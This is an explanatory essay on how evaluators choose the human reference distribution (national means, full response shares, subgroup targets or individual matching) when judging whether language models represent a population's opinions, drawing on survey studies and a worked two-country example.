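# Choosing the reference distribution when measuring whether a model represents a population

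## How a model is compared with a population

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters put to people. Some researchers compare the two sets of answers to see whose opinions a model's answers most resemble, because many people now take advice from these models. Others hope to use a model in place of survey respondents, who are slow and expensive to reach. Both kinds of work lead to claims such as "this model represents Europeans" or "this model is closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians". Such a claim has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies which human answers the model had to match.

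Those human answers, summarised in some chosen way, are the reference distribution. Evaluators have four main candidates for it:

- The national mean is the average answer of a country's respondents.
- The full response distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option.
- A subgroup target is the same set of shares for one group within the country, such as an age, income or religious group.
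- Individual-level matching drops the shares and checks the model's prediction for a particular person against that person's own answer.

The same model can pass on one of these benchmarks and fail badly on another.

### From a questionnaire to a score

Much of the human data comes from two surveys. The World Values Survey has given a standard questionnaire to representative national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981. According to its *About ESS* page, the European Social Survey is an academic survey, founded in 2001, that questions newly selected samples in more than thirty nations every two years.

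A survey item is a single question with a fixed set of answers. One European item asks people how far they agree that "the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels", from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). An item's response distribution is the share of valid answers that each option received. If 40 per cent chose 1, 10 per cent chose 2, nobody chose 3, 10 per cent chose 4 and 40 per cent chose 5, the distribution is 40/10/0/10/40. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) computes response distributions this way for 59 countries.

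A comparison starts with the choice of a population. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with all 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey of 2023–24, in 29 European countries and Israel. They reweighted each country's respondents to correct for groups that are less likely to take part. They did not weight countries by number of inhabitants, because the most populous ones would then have dominated the result. Their reference population therefore differs from the combined population of those countries, and they chose it before any model answered a question. The samples can also change, because the survey is moving from face-to-face interviews to forms that people fill in themselves. According to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection* page, these forms tend to draw younger and more educated respondents.

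Wightman and colleagues started with every question on values or opinions that was not specific to one country, 47 in all, then dropped eight that some of the models would not answer. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. Dropping them keeps the models comparable with one another, but it probably also removes some of the questions on which people disagree most.

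Wightman and colleagues asked each model each question 20 times and kept the most common answer. They didn't use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Other researchers keep the whole spread of answers, either by drawing many outputs or, like Jian and colleagues, by reading the probability of each answer letter. A model's response distribution is the share of its outputs, or of its probability, that falls on each option. It has the same form as a human response distribution, but 500 outputs from one model are very different from the answers of 500 people.

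The evaluator now has two sets of answers and must summarise each so that they can be compared. The summary could be a mean or the full set of shares. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) uses something in between. It takes the share in favour on each topic, then checks whether the model's shares rise and fall with the population's across topics.

Most such summaries take one question at a time, so they describe marginal distributions. A joint distribution also records how answers to several questions go together in the same people, for instance whether those who prize obedience also tend to be religious. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested something similar, which is how average answers to different questions correlate across groups. They compared two ways of making a model answer like a given group. Training the model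 further on text by members of the group brought its marginal distributions closer to the human ones. Persona prompts reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better, but neither method came close to the human correlations.

The last step is to express the comparison as a number. Two means can simply be subtracted. A common choice for two distributions is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Wightman and colleagues compare the model with each respondent individually. They divide the gap between the respondent's answer and the model's by the number of options, subtract the result from 1, and average over questions and people. Their ten models scored between 0.581 and 0.745.

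### Three forms of pluralism

These steps don't determine what a model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, and later surveys of the field have adopted its terms.

A model has Overton pluralism if its response presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect a viewpoint it is asked to adopt. It has distributional pluralism with respect to a particular group of people if it is as likely to give each answer as that group is.

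*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a country should drastically reduce immigration. Suppose 80 per cent of the population says no. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the arguments on each side. A steerable model argues from the far left or the far right, as the user asks. A distributional model answers "no" 80 per cent of the time and "yes" 20 per cent of the time.

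Distributional pluralism is the only one of the three that depends on how common each opinion is. An Overton response could stay the same even if opinion moved from 80/20 to 50/50. Steerability is a mixed case. If the viewpoint is an ethical theory, there may be a single faithful answer, but if it is "a rural voter", the evaluator must still choose between rural voters' average and their spread, because they disagree among themselves. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing distributions because groups of people and models both have a distribution over answers. They also concede that it is unclear whose distribution should be the target for a general chatbot.

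Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, say an evaluator must decide separately what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments count. The reference can be a whole population, countries and regions, or subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani treat modelling individuals as a related but separate problem, because guessing one user's views well does not show that a model represents a population. In the literature they reviewed, 18 attempts at distributional pluralism clearly stated a human reference. Ten used countries or regions, five used subgroups and three used an undivided population.

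### Two countries and three models

An invented example shows how much the benchmarks can differ. People in two countries answer the same five-point item. In country A, half the people live in cities and half in the countryside.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 3.0 |
| A, urban half | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 4.8 |
| A, rural half | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |
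| Country B | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 |

The two countries have the same mean answer, but four in five people in B give that answer and nobody in A does.

Now take three models, each of which an evaluator wants to test against country A.

- The constant model answers 3 every time.
- The totals model draws each answer at random in A's national proportions, 40/10/0/10/40, and ignores any persona prompt.
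- The swapped model does respond to personas, but the wrong way round. As a city dweller it answers in the rural proportions, and as a villager in the urban ones. Over equal numbers of both, its totals come out at exactly 40/10/0/10/40.

In the table below, "distance" is total variation distance. The last column gives the share of people in A whose own answer the model predicts correctly, given where they live. A model passes this test if it beats a baseline that predicts 5 for everyone, which is right for 40 per cent of them.

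| Model | National mean | Full distribution | Urban and rural targets | Single people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Pass (3.0) | Fail (distance 1) | Fail (distance 1) | Fail (0%) |
| Totals | Pass (3.0) | Pass (distance 0) | Fail (distance 0.5) | Fail (34%) |
| Swapped | Pass (3.0) | Pass (distance 0) | Fail (distance 1) | Fail (0%) |

The swapped model gets away with its error because a country's distribution is a weighted sum of the distributions of its groups:

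$$P_A = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{urban}} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{rural}}$$

Swapping the two groups' answers leaves the combined distribution unchanged. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with a two-option question on which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer the first option. A model that swaps the groups' answers has a distance of 0 from the combined distribution and 0.6 from each group's distribution.

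Totals are even less informative about individuals, because they show how many people gave each answer but not who gave it. To reproduce A's distribution, a model has to answer 1 for four people in ten, but it doesn't matter which four. The totals model assigns answers at random in A's proportions, so it is right about a given person with probability 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.34, which is worse than the lazy forecast.

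A model can do better on a harder benchmark and still fail an easier one. A model that drew from the correct urban and rural distributions would pass the first three benchmarks and get 68 per cent of individuals right. A cruder model that answered 5 for every city dweller and 1 for every villager would get 80 per cent right, but it would fail on the full distribution because its totals would be 50/0/0/0/50. Only a perfect prediction of every individual guarantees that a model passes the other three benchmarks.

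The constant model can also score higher than the totals model. On the score that Wightman and colleagues use, the constant model would get 0.64 in country A and the totals model 0.60, because their method would first reduce the totals model's answers to the most common one, 1 or 5. A similar effect may have occurred in their data. They note that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tended to answer at the midpoint of the scale, and these two also had the highest scores of the ten models. Two models are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the calculation for country A.

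Real models show the same gap between totals and individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of respondents to the General Social Survey, an American survey, and asked for the probability of each answer. Pooled over respondents, the models' answers came very close to the human distribution. But none of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with the same demographics. The table was right 59 per cent of the time.

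Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, ranked 30 countries twice for the same small open model, once by how well it followed each country's average answers across 42 items and once by how well it predicted individuals within the country. Of the 435 pairs of countries, 232 changed order between the two rankings, about as many as if the rankings were unrelated. The model's success on the averages therefore didn't indicate in which countries it would predict individuals better. Some of the changes in order are probably noise, since the individual predictions were close to worthless in every country.

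### Where the four positions part

Defenders of the four benchmarks could accept every number in these tables and still disagree. Part of the dispute is factual. If most countries resemble B, the mean describes most of their people and the choice of benchmark matters little, but if most resemble A, the mean may describe nobody. This raises the questions of how much people differ within countries, compared with the differences between countries, and what a relation between national averages allows us to infer about a person.

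Other disagreements concern measurement. The constant model's error in country A is zero, moderate or the maximum possible, depending on whether the evaluator subtracts means, averages gaps between people or compares shares, so the choice of distance has to fit the purpose. Interpreting a score also requires allowing for sampling variation, since two samples of the same population would differ a little, and for question format, which can change a model's answers.

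The remaining questions are about values. Should a reference for "Europe" give equal weight to each person or to each country? How small a group should have its own target? Should a model mirror a population at all? The totals model matches country A's opinions perfectly, but a citizen of A who asked it for advice on the same question twice could get opposite answers.

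## The case for national averages

Defenders of the national mean argue that culture belongs to groups, so a test of whether a model reflects a culture should compare the model with a property of the group. They favor the mean even though few people give exactly their country's average answer. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who produced the best-known country scores in the field, and his co-authors defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another, a definition reproduced in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*. On this view, the high average level of trust in Sweden is a fact about Swedish culture, even if an individual Swede distrusts strangers.

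### Aggregation and gravity

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the national average in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so studying it through individual differences contradicts the concept. They also argue that averaging removes random noise and arbitrary differences between individuals, leaving the nation's central tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation".

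Suppose each person's answer is the national tendency m plus a personal deviation d, which might come from temperament, a bad morning or a misread question. If the deviations are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers typically misses m by only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On a five-point question with a standard deviation of 1.2, one person's answer is typically 1.2 points from the national mean, but the average of 1,000 answers is typically within 0.04 points of it. A gap of 0.3 points between two countries is therefore easy to detect with a sample of 1,000 people from each, but not by comparing one person from each.

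Akaliyski and colleagues also explain why there should be a central tendency. They describe a national culture as a gravitational field that draws people into orbit around a common centre as they grow up. Religion, class and region also exert a pull, but in their account these subcultures orbit within the nation's field.

Akaliyski and colleagues used World Values Survey data and found that individuals' values cluster in concentric circles around their nation's centre. When they averaged people's values by town and region, nationality captured most of the variation between those places. Various groups from five large countries also formed distinct national clusters when plotted. Adding ethnic, linguistic, religious or socio-demographic categories to nationality explained almost nothing more.

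Averaging people into towns removes most of the differences between individuals before the comparison starts, so the result for towns and regions shows only that a town tends to resemble its country. Individuals may still differ from the national average, and how much they do is a separate question.

Africa is a harder test because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for language or culture. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, describes how Minkov and Hofstede grouped regions by the similarity of their average values to see whether regions of the same country would end up together. In sub-Saharan Africa, 58 of 64 regions did. Van Pinxteren objects that a regional border can cut through ethnic groups. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the national average no matter how much the groups differ.

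Van Pinxteren therefore repeated the exercise with 187 ethnolinguistic groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, and 67 per cent of them clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91 per cent of Minkov and Hofstede's regions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he used a different survey, mainly about democracy and government. Some of the clustering was also to be expected. All nine groups in Botswana clustered together, but Botswana is almost monolingual. In Zambia, each of the four groups landed in a different cluster. Groups from the same country do seem to resemble one another in most of these countries, but how strongly varies a great deal.

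### From answers to country scores

Hofstede's scores began with surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. *Cultures and Persons* describes the method that his and the other classic studies share. The researcher averages each question within each country, then runs a factor analysis to find sets of questions whose averages rise and fall together from country to country. Each set becomes a dimension, such as individualism, and each country gets a score on it. *National Differences in Individualism-Collectivism* (Alvarez and Duarte, 2024) compiles a list from Hofstede's figures in which individualism runs from 6 to 91, with Australia at 90, Denmark at 74 and China at 20.

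The Culture Factor, a commercial organisation that maintains the scores, explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that they have meaning only in relation to one another. A country that scores 43 is individualist compared with one at 28 and collectivist compared with one at 64. In October 2023 the organisation replaced the individualism scores with newer ones, and the United States dropped sharply. It suggests that the drop came from growing inequality in the United States and from a difference in sampling, since the original IBM sample was mostly white and the later one followed the census. If an evaluator had earlier found a model "as individualist as Americans", the new scores could have made that finding wrong even though the model had not changed.

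The other widely used benchmark is the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly reflects the importance of religion. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), successive survey waves since the early 1980s have reproduced both axes, and countries' relative positions have stayed very stable even as most countries became more secular and self-expressive. This stability is some of the best evidence for using averages, since the order of countries would change from wave to wave if the averages were pure noise.

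Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map and then placed models on it. They used the map's ten standard items, which cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petition-signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and personal autonomy. Their data held 393,536 sets of answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The calculation has four steps:

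1. Put the ten answers on a common scale, so that a ten-point question does not count for more than a four-point one.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums of the answers that capture most of the variation between people. These two captured 39 per cent of it.
3. Convert each person's two sums, PC1 and PC2, into map coordinates: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
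4. Average the coordinates of everyone in a country's survey for a given year, then average over the years.

Once the weights are fixed, calculating a person's coordinates from their ten answers takes only addition and multiplication by constants. So if no answers are missing, averaging people's coordinates gives the same point as calculating coordinates from the country's ten average answers. Two countries with the same ten averages therefore have the same position on the map, even if opinion is spread differently within them.

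Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", using ten wordings of the instruction, and averaged the resulting coordinates to place it on the map. They tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming a country in the instruction reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

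These models are now old, but newer ones also lean towards self-expression. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) put the ten questions to twelve models, including American, European and Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map. Exact positions were much less reliable, because changing only the tone of the instruction moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far as many countries are from one another. The national averages were good enough to reveal a shared lean across models, but they don't support a claim that a particular model is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands.

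### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The map covers broad values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) examines ordinary behaviour, such as laughing out loud or using a mobile phone. Its human data came from a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each of the 150 scenarios paired one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. A society's average for a scenario was typically based on about 54 ratings.

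Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give a scenario. They asked five times for each combination of society and scenario, and averaged the replies. They first explored the data with GPT-5. Before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they registered the prediction that these models would also make societies look more alike than they are.

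They measured error in both the size and the pattern of differences between societies. To measure size, they divided the standard deviation of the model's 90 estimates for each scenario by the standard deviation of the 90 survey averages. A ratio of 1 means that the model's estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do, and a model that gave every society the same worldwide average would score 0. To measure pattern, they correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The two measures are independent. If three societies average −1, 0 and 1, estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have a correlation of 1 but a ratio of 0.5, while estimates of 1, 0 and −1 have a ratio of 1 but a correlation of −1.

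| Model | Size ratio | Size ratio, corrected for survey noise | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Small samples make survey averages differ a little by chance, which exaggerates the real differences, so the third column corrects for this. After the correction, the models estimated the differences at about half their real size.

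The pattern was also weak, although its strength varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlations averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviour that respondents thought others might find vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write about such differences more explicitly, so more of them reach the training data. They call this explanation provisional because they had only 15 behaviours to compare.

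Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the prompt caused the models to understate the differences between societies. They asked the question more directly and, separately, replaced the rating scale with one from 0 to 100, but every model still understated the differences. Prompting in local languages, which they tried for 16 societies, removed between 22 and 69 per cent of the shortfall, depending on the model, but the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because respondents in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between the two in English or in Arabic.

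The models understated the differences between societies, but not simply because they avoided extreme numbers. Within a society, their ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey respondents' ratings did. The models may have learned too little about particular societies in training, or the prompts may not have drawn out all they had learned. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

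The human benchmark's samples were not nationally representative, and in the typical society about 70 per cent of respondents were students. Eriksson and colleagues compared the societies' averages on three other values from the same survey with those from representative surveys, and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. They also asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, which barely improved its match with the students' answers. These checks make it unlikely that the weak pattern is mainly a result of asking about the wrong population. They provide less support for the size ratio, because if recruitment differed between societies, some of the measured differences may come from the samples. The models would then be somewhat better than their ratios suggest.

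The national average suits this study because its claim is about how societies differ. That comparison uses one number per society, and the models were asked for that number, so it would make little sense to penalize them for not reproducing the spread of individual ratings. The samples were also too small to estimate that spread well. About a fifth of the variance between the survey averages was already sampling noise, and splitting about 54 ratings across six options would have produced even noisier targets.

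A test within a single country could have missed the problem. In earlier research on the United States, language models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants did. A model can correctly rate shouting as ruder than laughing almost everywhere and still be poor at predicting where people mind shouting most.

Averages suit other comparisons of this kind. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of 76 countries, tracks the standard deviation of country averages over time to test whether nations' values have grown apart. It treats disagreement within countries as a separate quantity.

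### What an average cannot separate

National averages can hide divisions within a country. The invented countries A and B have the same average, although A is split between city and countryside and B is not. If this were true of all ten questions used for the cultural map, A, B and a model that always answered 3 would all be at the same point on it.

Averaging people's answers is meant to cancel noise, such as misread questions, an effect known as the miracle of aggregation. In country A, averaging also removes the division between city and countryside, which isn't noise because where people live predicts how their answers deviate from the average.

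Brazil and Turkey are a real pair of this kind. They scored 38 and 37 on Hofstede's original individualism index, but Brazilians probably differ more from one another in their values. The original study of cultural tightness, by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, rated Turkey as "tight", meaning it enforces strong norms, and Brazil as "loose", meaning it tolerates more deviation. *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006* (Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth, 2017) reports a correlation of −0.58 between countries' tightness and the standard deviation of their people's values, so people in looser countries tend to hold more varied values.

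Brazil's regions also differ. *Comparing Regional Cultures Within a Country* (2010) draws on three research projects that used Hofstede's questionnaire there. One covered all 27 states, and the states fell into five regional clusters. A model could match the score of 38 without capturing any of these differences.

Defenders of averages have a good answer to part of this objection. A country score gives a position relative to other countries and, properly used, does not describe each inhabitant. The Culture Factor acknowledges that not everyone in a country reflects its culture, but considers the score meaningful because they all grew up within that culture. The near-tie between Brazil and Turkey then means only that the two have similar positions relative to other countries on one dimension. Akaliyski and colleagues could add that country A is an exaggerated example, since subcultures in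 their data stay close to the national centre.

That reply is enough to defend claims such as "this model's answers are closer to Sweden's average than to Bulgaria's", but not "this model represents Brazilians", which is a claim about the people as well as Brazil's place in a ranking.

Some defenders go further and treat the amount of disagreement as a second property of the country. Beugelsdijk and colleagues believe that Hofstede's framework works best at the national level, and that abandoning the country as a unit would discard what is useful along with what is flawed. But they also suggest that researchers who use country means should let the effect of a mean depend on how much people in that country vary. *Cultural distance in international business and management* (2015) likewise proposes measures of the distance between countries that account for variation within them.

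This correction works immediately for countries A and B, because the standard deviation of answers is 1.84 in A and 0.45 in B. Evaluators can make it with the World Values Survey, which publishes individual answers, but they can't make it with Hofstede's indices, because only the country scores are available.

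## The case for the full distribution of answers

Different populations can have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose the answers to a five-point question split 10/20/40/20/10 percent in country C and 0/40/40/0/20 percent in country D. Both have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. In C, equal numbers lean each way, while in D, 40% lean mildly one way and 20% are firmly at the opposite end. Anyone planning a policy in D would want to know about that 20%, but could learn about them only from the share of people who gave each answer.

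Defenders of the full response distribution say that disagreement is one of a population's characteristics. On this view, the constant model, which always answers 3, misrepresents country A despite getting the average right, because it leaves out all the disagreement. Matching the full distribution is also a stricter test. If two populations have the same share of people giving each answer, they must also have the same mean, standard deviation and most common answer, but none of those guarantees that the shares match.

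### Counting people instead of averaging them

Values researchers have had a similar dispute about people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values, such as tradition, security and hedonism, in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict, so someone who puts stimulation first will probably put tradition near the bottom. Schwartz described a country's culture by averaging these priorities over its people.

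Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object to averaging across people. Before psychologists average the items of a questionnaire scale, they check that the items rise and fall together. Researchers who average people rarely make the equivalent check, and Schwartz's theory implies that many people would fail it. In the ideal profiles that Witte and colleagues derive from the theory, the rank orders of a person who puts tradition first and a person who puts stimulation first correlate at −0.94. Averaging the two puts all ten values between rank 5 and rank 6.25, so the "average person" has almost no priorities even though both people have very clear ones.

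They instead compared each respondent's priorities with the ten ideal profiles, assigned the person to the best match if the correlation reached 0.5, and described each country by how common each type was. In two rounds of the European Social Survey, the share of people who best fitted the universalism type (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature) ranged from 2.0 per cent in Lithuania to 32.0 per cent in Finland.

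About 30 per cent of respondents matched no type. Witte and colleagues treat them as an eleventh category, but in one round it covered 54 per cent of Israelis, so the counts contain little information about the values of half that country. One advantage of the method over most tests of language models is that it classifies people by their whole set of priorities, so it keeps some record of which answers go together.

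### GlobalOpinionQA and its successors

The cross-country version of this benchmark for language models comes from Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and worried that models which favour certain opinions could make people's views more alike. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question they recorded the probability that a model gave each option, and the share of each country's respondents who chose it. The similarity between model *m* and country *c* over *n* questions is

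$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_m(q), P_c(q))\bigr)$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested one Anthropic model, whose answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Single questions reveal more than this ranking. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. Even in the United States, which the model resembled closely, 41 per cent of people chose the economy. The figure was 49 per cent in Turkey and 83 per cent in Russia.

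Telling the model to answer as a Russian replaced one lopsided distribution with another. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8 per cent to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of Russians hold. With the Russian prompt, this rose to 73.9 per cent, while "morally acceptable", which 42.1 per cent of Russians chose, got 0.5 per cent. The prompt still raised the model's overall similarity to Russia, so a model can score better while badly misrepresenting how Russians are divided on a question. Durmus and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree. Their score takes into account the share of people who give each answer, but not who those people are.

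An evaluator can also get a distribution from a model by asking it to state what percentage of people would choose each option. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared these stated percentages with the models' answer probabilities, using three open models and the 66 countries and regions of the World Values Survey. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the answer probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. The answer probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, while the stated percentages were slightly flatter than the human ones. The two methods agreed on the most likely answer for only 56 to 68 per cent of questions. A model can evidently describe a country's opinions well and still answer differently when told to answer for its people.

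Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the benchmark. When the prompt named no country, one model's stated percentages matched Mongolia second best of all the populations, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text in training. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any model that spreads its percentages evenly will resemble them. A high score is therefore weak evidence of cultural knowledge unless it is clearly better than the score from giving every option the same percentage.

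### Opinion in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. Its primary measures were Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, supplemented by a representativeness score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Wasserstein distance to its maximum. On a four-option question, a score of 95 per cent could mean that 15 per cent of answers would have to move one step to match the survey. GPT-4o mini scored 95.2 per cent on non-religious questions and 90.2 per cent on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models generally match Asian opinion on broad social issues but consistently fail on religion.

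That conclusion looks too strong given their own breakdown by topic. The high non-religious scores are the same as the scores for questions on government and politics. Gemini scored 89.5 per cent on the remaining non-religious questions, slightly below its score on religion, and GPT-4o mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8 per cent) than on religious ones. The gap also depends on which distance measure is used. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of the two primary measures, religious questions were no harder than others for GPT-4o mini and slightly easier for Gemini.

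The smaller open models provide better evidence of a problem on religious questions. In Taiwan, the smallest Llama 3.2 model had a divergence of 0.88 out of 1 on these questions in English and 0.81 in Chinese. Using the local language sometimes helped more. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala cut the divergence from 0.47 to 0.32.

### Consensus in ten countries

Comparing distributions one question at a time shows how many people disagree, but not whether people share an outlook across many questions. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory to measure this. It takes a group's answers to questions with no known correct answer and estimates three things:

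- the group's consensus answer to each question
- each person's "competence", meaning how closely that person follows the consensus
- how much of the pattern of agreement between people a single shared outlook explains

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 subject areas. They first correlated each respondent's answers with every other respondent's. The main axis of the resulting table, its first eigenvector, gives each person's competence. If λ₁ is the eigenvalue of that axis and the λᵣ are all the eigenvalues, the strength of the consensus is

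$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}$$

The consensus answer to a question is an average that gives more weight to more competent respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor calculated it once from the people's answers and once from 60 sets of model answers, produced by ten models with six prompts each. They split the countries into a more ethnically diverse half, including Malaysia and Peru, and a less diverse half, including Japan and Greece.

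| Subject area | Countries | Matching consensus answers | Consensus strength, models minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | More diverse | 80% | +0.23 |
| Corruption | Less diverse | 88% | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | More diverse | 36% | +0.20 |
| Science and technology | Less diverse | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | More diverse | 44% | −0.03 |
| Happiness and well-being | Less diverse | 36% | −0.31 |

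On corruption, the models' consensus mostly matched the human one but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models' answers were similar to one another but mostly differed from people's. On happiness in the less diverse countries, people's answers showed a clear consensus that the models' answers lacked. The models' consensus was stronger than the human one in 18 of the 24 combinations of subject and country group.

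However, Pothugunta and Lalor turned off random sampling, so these 60 sets of answers vary only by model and prompt and do not represent 60 simulated citizens. They found that ten models resemble one another more than people do on most subjects, but this does not show how varied a population any one of those models would simulate.

### Why models' answers vary too little

Under-dispersion means that a model's answers vary less than those of the people it is supposed to match. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tracked it through successive stages of training. Each model received a roughly 60-word description of a World Values Survey respondent and predicted that person's answer. The test covered six questions in 12 countries. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real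 answers.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Correct predictions | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Preference-trained version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

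Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses to requests, removed about half the spread and barely improved accuracy. Training on survey answers made the model more accurate but reduced the spread further, and for Nigeria the ratio fell to 0.11. For a question on whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the survey-trained model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, whereas Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.95. The model's answer describes Kenyan opinion poorly, even though many people would prefer it.

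Some of this narrowing is what anyone should expect from guessing with limited information. If Y is a person's answer and X is what the model knows about the person, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

A model that always gives the expected answer for a person's group reproduces only the variance between groups, the first term on the right. In country A the total variance is 3.40, of which 3.24 lies between city and countryside and 0.16 within them. A model that has each person's location could therefore reproduce 98 per cent of the standard deviation, while one without it would answer 3 every time and reproduce none.

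*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that conventional supervised models lose variance too. It also gives a reason to doubt that safety training is a general cause, because removing that training from two models raised one's variance ratio from 0.85 to 0.90 but lowered the other's from 0.67 to 0.45.

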